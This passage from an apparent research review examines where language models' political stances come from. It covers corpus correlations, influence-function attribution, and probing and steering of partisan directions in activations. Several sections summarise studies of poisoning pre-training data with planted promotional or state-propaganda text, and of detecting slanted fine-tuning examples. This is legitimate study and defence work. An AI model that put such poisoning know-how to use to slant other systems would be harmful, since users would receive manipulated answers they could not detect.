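where *s*(*t*) is the model's stance on topic *t* and *x*(*t*) is the stance of the text. If the topic-level explanation is right, *b* should be clearly positive and *g* near zero. Falcon would be almost neutral on migration, where RefinedWeb's stance is 0.09 to the left, and firmest on the environment, where it is 0.59. If the global explanation is right, *g* should be positive and *b* near zero. Eight points would give a very uncertain slope, so it would be better to match documents to each of the 239 statements.

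Comparing each model with the other models' corpora won't help much. The correlations between the four pre-training datasets range from 0.93 to 0.997, so a model that matches its own corpus will match the others almost as well.

OLMo 2's post-trained versions took no clear side on law and order, where a uniform left lean would predict opposition. This fits the topic-level explanation, because OLMo 2's main pre-training corpus is fairly balanced on law and order (−0.15). Migration fits less well, because the same models opposed restricting it although the corpus is about as balanced on that topic (−0.17). The example answers from post-training might explain the difference. Among those that took a side on restricting migration, 17 were in favour and 87 against, a stance of −0.67, compared with −0.39 on law and order. That would still be learning topic by topic, though 104 documents is a small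 basis for it.

### Thirty-two court cases

The results of a study of American court cases are harder to explain by a uniform lean. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 questions about Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had put each question to at least 1,500 Americans. The researchers asked each of eight models every question 30 times, in six forms, and recorded how often the model sided with the Court.

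To measure the text's stance, the researchers searched five public corpora for keywords from each case. From Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, they collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour).

The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the scores for Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the opinions of the Democrats surveyed. A model with only a general left lean should have shown roughly the opposite pattern, agreeing with the Court where Democrats do, regardless of the text on each case.

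The wording problem is also much smaller here. About two thirds of the decisions were conservative, but the published scores for Dolma average about 3.4 for both conservative and liberal decisions (again, a calculation that is not in the paper), so the documents did not favour either kind. A model that always took the liberal side would therefore have a correlation of about zero with this corpus, and a uniform lean can't produce correlations of 0.57 or 0.63.

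This is the best correlational evidence for the topic-level explanation, provided that the scores are sound, but some look strange. The documents about *Trump v. Vance*, in which the Court allowed state prosecutors to seek Donald Trump's tax records, average 1.51, or strongly against the decision. That would be surprising in a corpus that leans left. The question in the paper's sample prompt for the handgun case is whether a document supports letting governments ban handguns, which is the opposite of what the Court decided. If the scores for some cases are reversed, both the correlations and the averages of 3.4 could change. The researchers compared Llama's scores with a human annotator's on 60 documents and found a rank correlation of 0.68, but this check would not reveal whether the question was reversed.

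The match is also not specific to a model's own training data. Six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its pre-training data, and at 0.48 with surveyed Democrats. Xu and colleagues compared these two correlations with a test designed for correlations that share a variable, and found that the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o and both OLMo models, however, matched the text significantly more closely than they matched any of the human groups.

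### An uneven corpus

*From Data to Model in Bias* (Jaebeom You and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus that Google used for its T5 and PaLM models. Language models rated the documents while playing people with different political views, so that no single outlook decided the ratings. The text leaned strongly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. The paper reports evidence that the corpus's leanings carry over to models' answers.

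The topic-level explanation requires the training text's political lean to differ by topic, but these particular differences don't fit the survey results in the previous section very well. Government spending was among the issues on which the surveyed models leaned furthest left. If balanced text produces balanced stances, spending should have been one of their more moderate topics.

The studies may disagree partly because they define economic topics differently. RefinedWeb is also a web corpus, but Ceron and colleagues found that about three quarters of its documents that take a view on free markets and deregulation oppose them. If two studies disagree about whether the training text leans either way on economics, they are unlikely to predict the same economic stance for a model trained on it.

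### Amount and balance

The formula for a dataset's stance ignores how much text there is. Nine documents in favour of a policy and one against give a stance of 0.8, and so do 9,000 in favour and 1,000 against. Perhaps the balance of the text determines which side a model favours and the amount determines how strongly.

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what models learn, describes work in which models answered a factual question more accurately when more of the pre-training documents were related to it, and less accurately when those documents were removed. The amount of text could affect opinions differently, because extra text on a contested topic often adds arguments for both sides.

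The OLMo 2 models were close to neutral on law and order, even though RefinedWeb and the Pile both contain more documents that take a side on it than on any other category except liberal society. Those documents are fairly evenly split, which suggests that the firmness of a model's stance depends more on the balance between sides than on the amount of text. However, this is a single policy, and the one on which the classifier is least accurate.

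Across all eight policies in RefinedWeb, the number of documents and the strength of the imbalance are correlated at about 0.45, so separating their effects would take more topics. The court cases could provide them, since some have 35 times as many documents as others. If the number of documents matters, OLMo's stances should match the text more closely on the cases with the most documents.

### Before and after post-training

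Ceron and colleagues found the same pattern of stances in OLMo 3's base model as in its post-trained versions. In their earlier analysis of OLMo 2, the correlation between the model's stances and the training data was 0.88 for the base model and its main corpus, and rose only to 0.93 after preference training. They take this as evidence that the models' stances come mainly from pre-training.

Other researchers have found base models to be roughly neutral. On this basis, Rozado suggested in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) that pre-training might contribute little to models' politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues in which post-trained models were further left than base models on both economic and cultural questions. In Bladon and Bent's experiment with disputes between countries, six of the seven base models were close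 to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families shifted in the direction expected from their developer's home country, with Western models moving against China and most Chinese models moving towards it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation does not depend on the overall strength of the stances. If a base model's stances were all a tenth as strong as those in its training text, the correlation would still be 1, but the model's answers would look neutral. Ceron and colleagues found that base models' stances were weak and their answers inconsistent.

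Suppose a base model answers at random 80% of the time and takes the left-wing side in the remaining 20%. Its average stance score will be 0.2. If post-training only teaches it to answer the question every time, the score will rise to 1 even though the training added no political content. Left-leaning training examples could cause the same rise. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these two explanations.

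OLMo 3's post-training data could help test whether each stance follows the training text on its own topic. Its example answers are significantly more one-sided than the pre-training text on welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration, but not on law and order, free markets or public spending. If each stance does follow the text, training on these answers should strengthen the stances on the first five policies more than those on the other three. If the training mainly makes answers more consistent, or creates a general lean, the stances on free markets and public spending should strengthen too.

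*Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that training on example answers generally set the values the models expressed, and that preference training rarely changed those values afterwards.

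## Can a stance be traced to particular documents?

The evidence in the previous section compares whole corpora with whole sets of stances, whereas data attribution estimates which training documents caused a given output, such as an answer in favour of a higher minimum wage. If the topic-level explanation is right, most of those documents should be about wages. If a general tendency produced the answer, many of them should be about other subjects. If refusal training produced it, they should include examples of declining to answer.

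Researchers can search the training text for passages that match the output, estimate each document's influence from the model's gradients (explained below), or retrain the model with documents added or removed. Only retraining shows directly that documents had an effect, but retraining once for every document would take far too much computation.

### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word sequences in an OLMo model's answer that appear verbatim in the model's training data, then shows the user the source documents. It searches data from every stage of training, several trillion word fragments in all, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

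A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. A search for exact wording also misses documents that make the same argument in other words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found little verbatim overlap. Of the text that did match, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. That small share isn't surprising, since a decision is probably just a few words long, but it means this kind of search reveals little about why the model chose one side.

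Matching works better when the text of interest has distinctive wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied government-scripted Chinese newspaper articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes officially approved content. They searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million (1.64%) did. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this text.

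Waight and colleagues couldn't search the training data of commercial models, so they looked for signs of memorisation. They gave five of these models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

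State media is also common in other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from existing pre-training corpora and found that state media made up 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. None of these searches shows how much the text changed a model's answers.

### Estimating influence from gradients

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is low when the model gives the text a high probability. A *gradient* lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight in the model increased. Training on a document changes the weights to lower that document's loss. If an answer's gradient is similar to the document's, the same change also makes that answer more likely.

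An *influence function* uses this similarity to estimate what would happen if developers removed one document and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

- *z* is a training document, and *z*′ is the test text, here the model's answer.
- *L* is the loss, and ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*z*′) are the gradients for the document and the answer, both calculated at the trained model's weights.
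- ᵀ turns the answer's gradient from a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H* is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training data holds the model in place there.

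A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. The score divided by the number of training documents estimates how much the answer's loss would rise.

Here is an invented model with only two weights. The answer "The minimum wage should rise" has the gradient (1, 0.5), document A has (2, 1), and document B has (−1, 3). With unit curvature, *H*⁻¹ changes nothing, so each score is the sum of the products of matching entries:

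*I*(A) = 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

*I*(B) = 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

Both documents make the answer more likely, but A has five times as much influence. If there were 1,000 training documents, removing A would raise the answer's loss by about 0.0025.

A different curvature can reverse the order. If the curvature is 5 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the inverse multiplies the two products by 0.2 and 2. A then scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and B scores −0.2 + 3 = 2.8. The full matrix for a real model would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Their rankings depend partly on the approximation.

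A high score may also mean only that a document is about wages. Sindlinger and colleagues deal with a similar problem in grammar and factual knowledge by subtracting a document's influence on an incorrect alternative. For a stance, the natural alternative is the opposite answer. Suppose that "The minimum wage should not rise" has the gradient (1, −0.5). With unit curvature, the scores are:

| | Influence on "should rise" | Influence on "should not rise" | Difference |
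|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Document B | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 |

Document A makes both answers more likely, as a neutral article about wages might. Document B has less influence than A on the "should rise" answer, but three times as much on the choice between the two answers. A study that ranked documents only by their influence on the "should rise" answer would wrongly place A above B as a source of the model's stance.

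The formula also relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. It assumes training reached a minimum of the loss, although developers normally stop earlier. It estimates the effect of removing one document, which can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. The true effect of removing a document also varies with random features of training, such as the order of the data.

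### Do the estimates find the right documents?

Two evaluations from November 2026 give reasons for caution. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on a full corpus, and again on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained on the full corpus learned the fact or pattern, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

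The results varied widely. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern itself. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found perfectly, and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

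In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether attribution methods agree. They compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, scoring 1,000 training documents for each. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, the similarity of texts according to a separate model, or shared words. Agreement was much stronger within families than between them, and the rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family.

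Different methods could produce very different lists of the documents behind a stance. Low agreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, since each may detect a different kind of influence.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that the methods grouped together. Several methods, including a gradient-based one, sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about when the model's knowledge ends. The topics differ, but in both kinds of example the assistant talks about its own limits. If a model declines to take a side on abortion, the examples with the most influence on that answer might likewise be refusals about something else. The refusal explanation predicts this, but only retraining without those examples could show that they caused the behaviour.

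### Finding slanted examples

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues ran the most direct political test of attribution in *F-INE* (2025). They added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a clean set of about 1,000 example answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined set. In one slanted example, the user asks for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, and the answer gives them but adds that critics doubt their effect. Negative responses increased by 40% on Biden and 60% on abortion, though they used only ten test questions for each topic.

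The researchers then tried to find the slanted examples with f-INE. Existing methods can rate the same example as crucial in one training run and irrelevant in the next, so f-INE treats influence as a statistical test. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradients of a batch of examples match the gradient of a test question, both with and without the example under study. An example scores highly if the two sets of measurements are easy to tell apart. LESS, an earlier method, averages the similarities instead, and can miss an example whose effect appears in only a few extreme measurements. One such example, a story about Biden's childhood with a mildly unflattering ending, scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS.

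f-INE placed more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of its ranking. LESS managed 44%, and a random order would give 20%. f-INE's scores also varied less across three training runs. This is good evidence that gradients contain information about the sources of a political slant. But the top fifth held about 220 examples and there were only 100 slanted ones, so most of those that f-INE flagged must have been harmless.

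Tracing a default stance would be much harder, because Panda and colleagues knew which examples they had added, and those examples made up nearly a tenth of a small dataset. Their test also can't separate the topic-level explanation from the global one, since it measured only whether f-INE found the slanted examples, not whether text on other subjects affected the model's stance on Biden.

### Training again with different text

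Waight and colleagues went beyond matching by giving Llama 2 13B more pre-training on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and ordinary web pages. They then trained every version on the same example answers in English, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

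After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answers were more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets raised the score by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy. The other state-controlled news covered similar topics, so the difference between the two news sets probably comes from the scripted articles' slant and not just their subject.

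The experiment may exaggerate the effect of such text in ordinary training. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese before, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more. All the questions were about China, so the results can't show whether the model became more favourable to one government or adopted a broader outlook, such as that of a state newspaper.

In the same paper's tests of commercial models, human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it wasn't. Across 37 other countries, models asked in the national language gave more favourable answers about governments that tightly control the media. That pattern didn't extend to questions about the United States or China. These results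 fit the topic-level explanation better than a general change of outlook.

However, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. This may also be topic-by-topic learning, if Chinese state media cover those governments favourably, or it may reflect a broader sympathy for such governments. A comparison between languages also can't rule out the effects of other differences between Chinese and English text.

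Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch, which gives more control. They first showed that text planted on the open web could plausibly survive developers' filters and enter pre-training data. They then mixed small amounts of text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the pre-training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They measured the effect by how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

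| Model | Planted share of pre-training text | Rise before post-training | Rise after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

Even one part in 100,000 of planted text clearly changed the larger base model. But most of the effect disappeared after post-training on general chat and safety examples, none of which came from the planted text. The larger models kept less of the effect than the smaller ones.

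Company preferences may not behave like political stances, and even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. If the result did carry over, a document could strongly influence a base model's stance but hardly affect the finished assistant's. Yet the political lean of real models tends to grow during post-training, as the previous section described. The political text in pre-training may be too plentiful and varied for post-training to erase its effect, or post-training may add a lean of its own. Attributing only the base model's answers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

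### Why a stance is harder to trace than a fact

A corpus may have only a few sentences that mention where a minor politician was born, and a search for the politician's name will find most of them. A model's support for a higher minimum wage could come from news reports, economics papers, forum arguments and party manifestos, many of which never state a position explicitly.

Suppose a million documents together move a model's stance from 0 to 0.5. If each contributes equally, removing one changes the stance by 0.0000005. If the stance also varies by 0.01 between training runs on identical data, a researcher would have to remove 20,000 documents to produce a change that large, so a ranking of individual documents by their effect on the stance would be mostly noise.

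Even facts can remain in a model when their most obvious sources are removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the tested facts that its corpus covered right. After they removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, the retrained model got 261 of those facts wrong. It still got about 400 right, presumably from indirect evidence or sentences that the filter missed. A stance probably has more indirect support than most facts do.

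The influential documents may also share something other than a topic. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animal welfare. The passages in each pair shared a topic but differed in one feature, such as how certain they sounded. They report that attribution to single documents was too unstable for such small differences, so they fine-tuned models on 100 passages of each type and compared the results. Confident claims and moral vocabulary made Llama 3.2 1B favour animal welfare more than their plainer counterparts did, while hedged language and concrete sensory description had the opposite effect. Nine of the ten features shifted Mistral 7B in the same direction as Llama, though some of these effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

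The number of documents on each side may be a poor guide to a model's stance. If supporters of a policy write in confident moral language and its opponents write cautious technical reports, the supporters' text could affect the model's stance more, even if both sides write the same amount.

Scoring documents against a single answer can also favour those with similar wording over those with a similar message. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the answer's gradient with the gradient of a direction in the model's activations. The score then estimates how much a document strengthens a trait, such as malice, rather than how much it raises the probability of one answer. They tested this on fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were flawed, for instance with bad medical advice. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the model's answers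 less malicious, and the method worked better than standard influence functions.

A researcher could use a party direction in the same way to find documents that push a model left in general. But as the first section explained, such a direction may only represent who is speaking, so the documents found this way might teach the model to recognise Democrats without making it agree with them.

### What a full test would need

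No published study appears to have traced a model's default left or right stance to particular documents. Ceron and colleagues correlated stances with whole corpora. Panda and colleagues recovered slanted examples that they had added themselves. Waight and colleagues showed that extra text can change a model's stance, but this does not identify the source of the stance the model already had.

The test would require a model whose complete training data is public and which is small enough to train many times. Influence scores could suggest which groups of documents to examine, sorted by topic, source or style, but the evidence would come from removing each group and retraining. For the minimum wage, three removals would be especially informative:

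| Text removed | Topic-level explanation | Global explanation | Refusal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning documents about wages | The wage stance moves right and others stay | All stances move slightly right, or none do | Little changes |
| Left-leaning documents about everything except wages | The wage stance stays | The wage stance moves right too | Little changes |
| Examples of declining political requests | Little changes | Little changes | The balance of wage answers changes |

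The second removal separates the topic-level and global explanations most clearly, because it leaves all the text about wages in place. Each version would need a control with the same amount of neutral text removed, and several training runs to show how much stances vary by chance. Small models answer political questions inconsistently, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they give to two opposed answers, as Brazilek and Dunn did for animal welfare. Researchers would also have to measure refusals separately, before and after post-training.

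Sorting the documents accurately may be the biggest obstacle. One of Ceron and colleagues' classifiers missed about half of the left-leaning news articles. If a classifier missed as much of the left-leaning training text, about half would remain after the removal. If the model's stance then didn't change, the remaining text might be the reason.

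## Is there one left–right direction inside a model, or several?

Training must have left something in the model that produces its stance on a topic, whichever documents that stance came from. If one general tendency sets the stances on every topic, the topics should share a left–right quantity inside the model. If the model learned each stance separately, it could use a separate quantity for each topic. Researchers have used probes, steering and ablation to try to tell which is the case.

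### Reading, moving and removing

Let *h* be an activation and *w* a direction, written as a list of numbers with a total length of 1. The activation's score on the direction is the dot product *h*·*w*, the sum of the products of matching entries. A linear probe turns this score into a prediction. If the label is a number, such as a politician's voting score, the prediction is

*y* = *k*(*h*·*w*) + *m*,

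where *k* and *m* are constants that researchers fit along with *w*. If there are two labels, such as Republican and Democrat, they usually fit the probability of one of them:

*P*(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*h*·*w*) − *m*)).

Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, which changes the score by α. Ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, which sets the score to zero and leaves the part of *h* at right angles to *w* unchanged. In both cases, the model's remaining layers run on the new activation.

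In an invented example, the activation *h* = (3, 1) has a score of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8). Steering *h* with α = −2 gives (1.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.6. Ablating *w* from *h* instead gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of 0.

### Lawmakers and newspapers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. For each head, they used a separate probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Llama 2 7B needed 1,024 probes because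 it has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

The best probe in each model predicted scores for unseen politicians that had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better than linear ones, which suggests that a straight line captures most of the information.

Party alone could account for much of that 0.85 correlation. A probe that perfectly separated two parties of equal size, but ordered the members within each party at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75 (this calculation is not in the paper). The probes probably also picked up some differences within the parties, but fewer than one might infer from 0.85.

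The models might also have memorised the voting scores, which are public. To check, Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as each of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The probes' predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the models represent something general about left and right, since newspapers don't have voting records. It is weaker evidence about individual topics, because both the politicians and the outlets have overall reputations that a model could use without knowing their position on any issue.

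The researchers then steered the models as the models wrote short essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration, gun control and free speech. They used seven steering strengths and six numbers of heads, for a total of 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human annotators on a sample. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The correlation was positive on every issue, strongest on immigration and abortion, and weaker on subjects such as free speech and trust in science.

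Steering also worked on two events after Llama 2's training data ends, including the 2023 strike by American car workers. The model can't have learned a stance on that strike from text about it, so the direction must apply to new cases. But its training data presumably included a great deal about earlier strikes, so a direction specific to labour disputes would have been enough to steer its answers about this one.

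Without steering, all three models' essays leaned liberal on average. Each essay began with "I believe that", which makes it harder for a model to stay neutral.

### A party direction from tweets

Tam gave the model politicians' tweets instead of their names. When she asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. Her probes found much more information about party in the model's activations. She scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose to intervene at layer 18, where the AUC was 0.945 (or 0.935 in cross-validation, a stricter test on tweets left out of the fitting), because later layers could still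 respond to the change.

She tested steering and ablation on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. The table paraphrases some of the completions.

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right | Party direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | insure every American, more fairly | be a nightmare for taxpayers | be a step back for patients and doctors |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be reckless | raise costs for people who are already ill | cause a public health crisis |
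| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a grave threat to democracy | a power grab by Trump | a disaster for democracy |
| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing, a champion of the working class | the radical left | Vermont in the US Senate |

Steering reversed the stance on Medicare for All and the minimum wage, but on Obamacare the left-steered and right-steered completions both opposed repeal. On the Supreme Court, the left-steered completion opposed adding judges, which is usually the Republican position, while the right-steered one went on to defend the idea as constitutional. Tam presents examples and recurring patterns rather than success rates, so it is hard to know how common such failures were.

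The direction seems to control the apparent speaker more reliably than the speaker's conclusions. The model often supported its claims with invented quotations from real people. In the right-steered completion on Medicare for All, for example, the Republican congressman Mo Brooks warns of a 20–30% tax increase. In the left-steered completion on the Supreme Court, Barack Obama calls expanding the Court a mistake. Tam could find no source for these statements, although the model got the people's general political alignments right. Such quotations are to be expected if the direction only represents who is speaking, as the first section suggested.

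Steering also changed some answers that weren't about politics. When asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. But steering had no clear effect on its answers about which car to buy or the best energy source for a home. If the direction switched the model to a whole conservative or progressive character, its answers about electric cars and solar panels might have changed too. This is only mild evidence against such a switch, because it comes from two prompts at the lowest steering strength.

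The ablation results are more informative about a general lean. If the model had such a lean stored outside the party direction, removing that direction should have left completions that all leaned the same way. Instead, the completion on Medicare for All was conservative and the one on Obamacare was liberal. Tam describes the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning, but it calls court-packing a disaster, which is closer to the Republican position. The completions on Sanders and the minimum wage were roughly neutral. These differences suggest that at least part of what remained was specific to each topic, although single completions can also vary by chance.

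### What the party direction is made of

A simpler way to find a party direction is to subtract the average activation for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican ones. At layer 18, this direction had an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the probe. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions.

Tam's gap could also have a less interesting cause. Suppose only two entries of an activation differ between the parties, each by 1 on average. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, which mostly reflects something unrelated such as tweet length, has a standard deviation of 3. The difference of averages weights both entries equally, so noise in the second lowers the AUC to 0.68 if the entries are independent and normally distributed. A probe can learn to rely on the first entry, which has an AUC of 0.92 by itself. The gap in this example is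 about as large as Tam's, yet nearly all the useful information is in one dimension.

Her sparse autoencoder gives better evidence of several parts. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party, five had a recognisable political theme. For each feature, Tam read the 30 tweets that activated it most:

| Feature | Theme | Leaning of the top 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
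| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition to the other party | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, especially abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

The other features were harder to interpret. Feature 7612, for instance, was active on angry tweets from both parties.

This list fits each explanation only partly. The party direction combines narrower parts, which a single general quantity would not have. But most of those parts cover several topics, grouped the way politicians group them when they attack opponents or rally supporters. Separate topic-by-topic learning would more naturally give one feature for guns and another for abortion. The features may partly reflect the autoencoder's training data, since members of Congress often combine subjects this way. An autoencoder trained on encyclopaedia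 articles might divide politics differently.

The features also miss some of the information. A probe on the features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the probe on the full activations, though the gap almost disappears by the last layer.

### Four directions instead of one

It is hard to tell from a probe trained on party labels whether a model represents economic and social views separately, because American politicians who are conservative on one are usually conservative on the other. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* therefore uses a separate direction for each. To show why this might matter, it cites the French National Front, which people commonly call far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies.

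The researchers took 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that rates the bias of news outlets, and had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing statements about them. The statements covered four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left | Right | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, voting, free speech |
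| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

They found a direction for each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using three methods: the difference of averages, a probe, and the line along which the left–right differences vary most (their first principal component). The probes were the most accurate, identifying the side of 92% to 96% of new statements at the best layer for each dimension, averaged over the four dimensions.

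To compare directions, the researchers used the cosine, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 3 8B, with the principal-component method, the cosine between the directions for economic equality and civil authority was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model confuses a left-wing idea with a right-wing one in its early layers and separates them later.

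Authority is the right-wing end of the civil dimension, and the paper treats each right-wing direction as the reverse of the left-wing one. So the cosine between the two left-wing ends, equality and liberty, is −0.85 at layer 8 and +0.17 at layer 28. At layer 28, the directions for left-wing economic and left-wing civil views are therefore slightly aligned.

The early figure may have little to do with left and right. The keywords defining economic equality include regulation and a planned economy, while those for civil authority include regulation and centralisation. A model that represented only support for state control would therefore produce a high cosine between the two directions. The principal-component method also finds whatever varies most between the paired statements, which need not be politics. In several of the eight models, its directions separated left from right barely better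 than chance, even at the best layer.

The strongest evidence for several directions is how the probes performed on new data. The researchers tested their four specialised probes, and a probe trained on a single left–right axis, on statements based on a political quiz called 8values and on material from AllSides. The single-axis probe did about as well as the others on statements like those in the training data, but its accuracy fell on the new ones, while the specialised probes stayed accurate. However, the researchers had also used 8values to choose the keywords for their training statements, which may have given the specialised probes an advantage.

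They also ran every probe on the full set of new statements, so the economic probe, for example, had to classify statements about religion. The paper describes its probes as accurate on the new data but doesn't discuss this test separately. If an economic probe can sort religious statements into left and right, the two dimensions must share something, which would count against the paper's claim to have disentangled them.

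The directions could also steer the models. When Mistral 7B was prompted about whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive social impact, its most likely next words were positive. Steering it left along the economic direction strengthened these positive predictions. Steering it right made the likely next words negative in the middle layers, but in the last two layers "subject" (as in "subjective") replaced them. Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. If the steering agreed with a statement's lean, political words appeared, and if it disagreed, "neutral" became more likely. This matters for the refusal explanation because steering can change the likely words in a model's middle layers and still end in a refusal to take sides.

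Some topics, including health care, were hard to steer. The paper suggests that its mostly American headlines may have distorted the economic direction, because the US relies more on private health care than many European countries do. Alternatively, the models may have a firm stance on health care that the economic direction doesn't control. In the voter survey described earlier, most models had identical left-wing scores on health care even when they differed on other issues.

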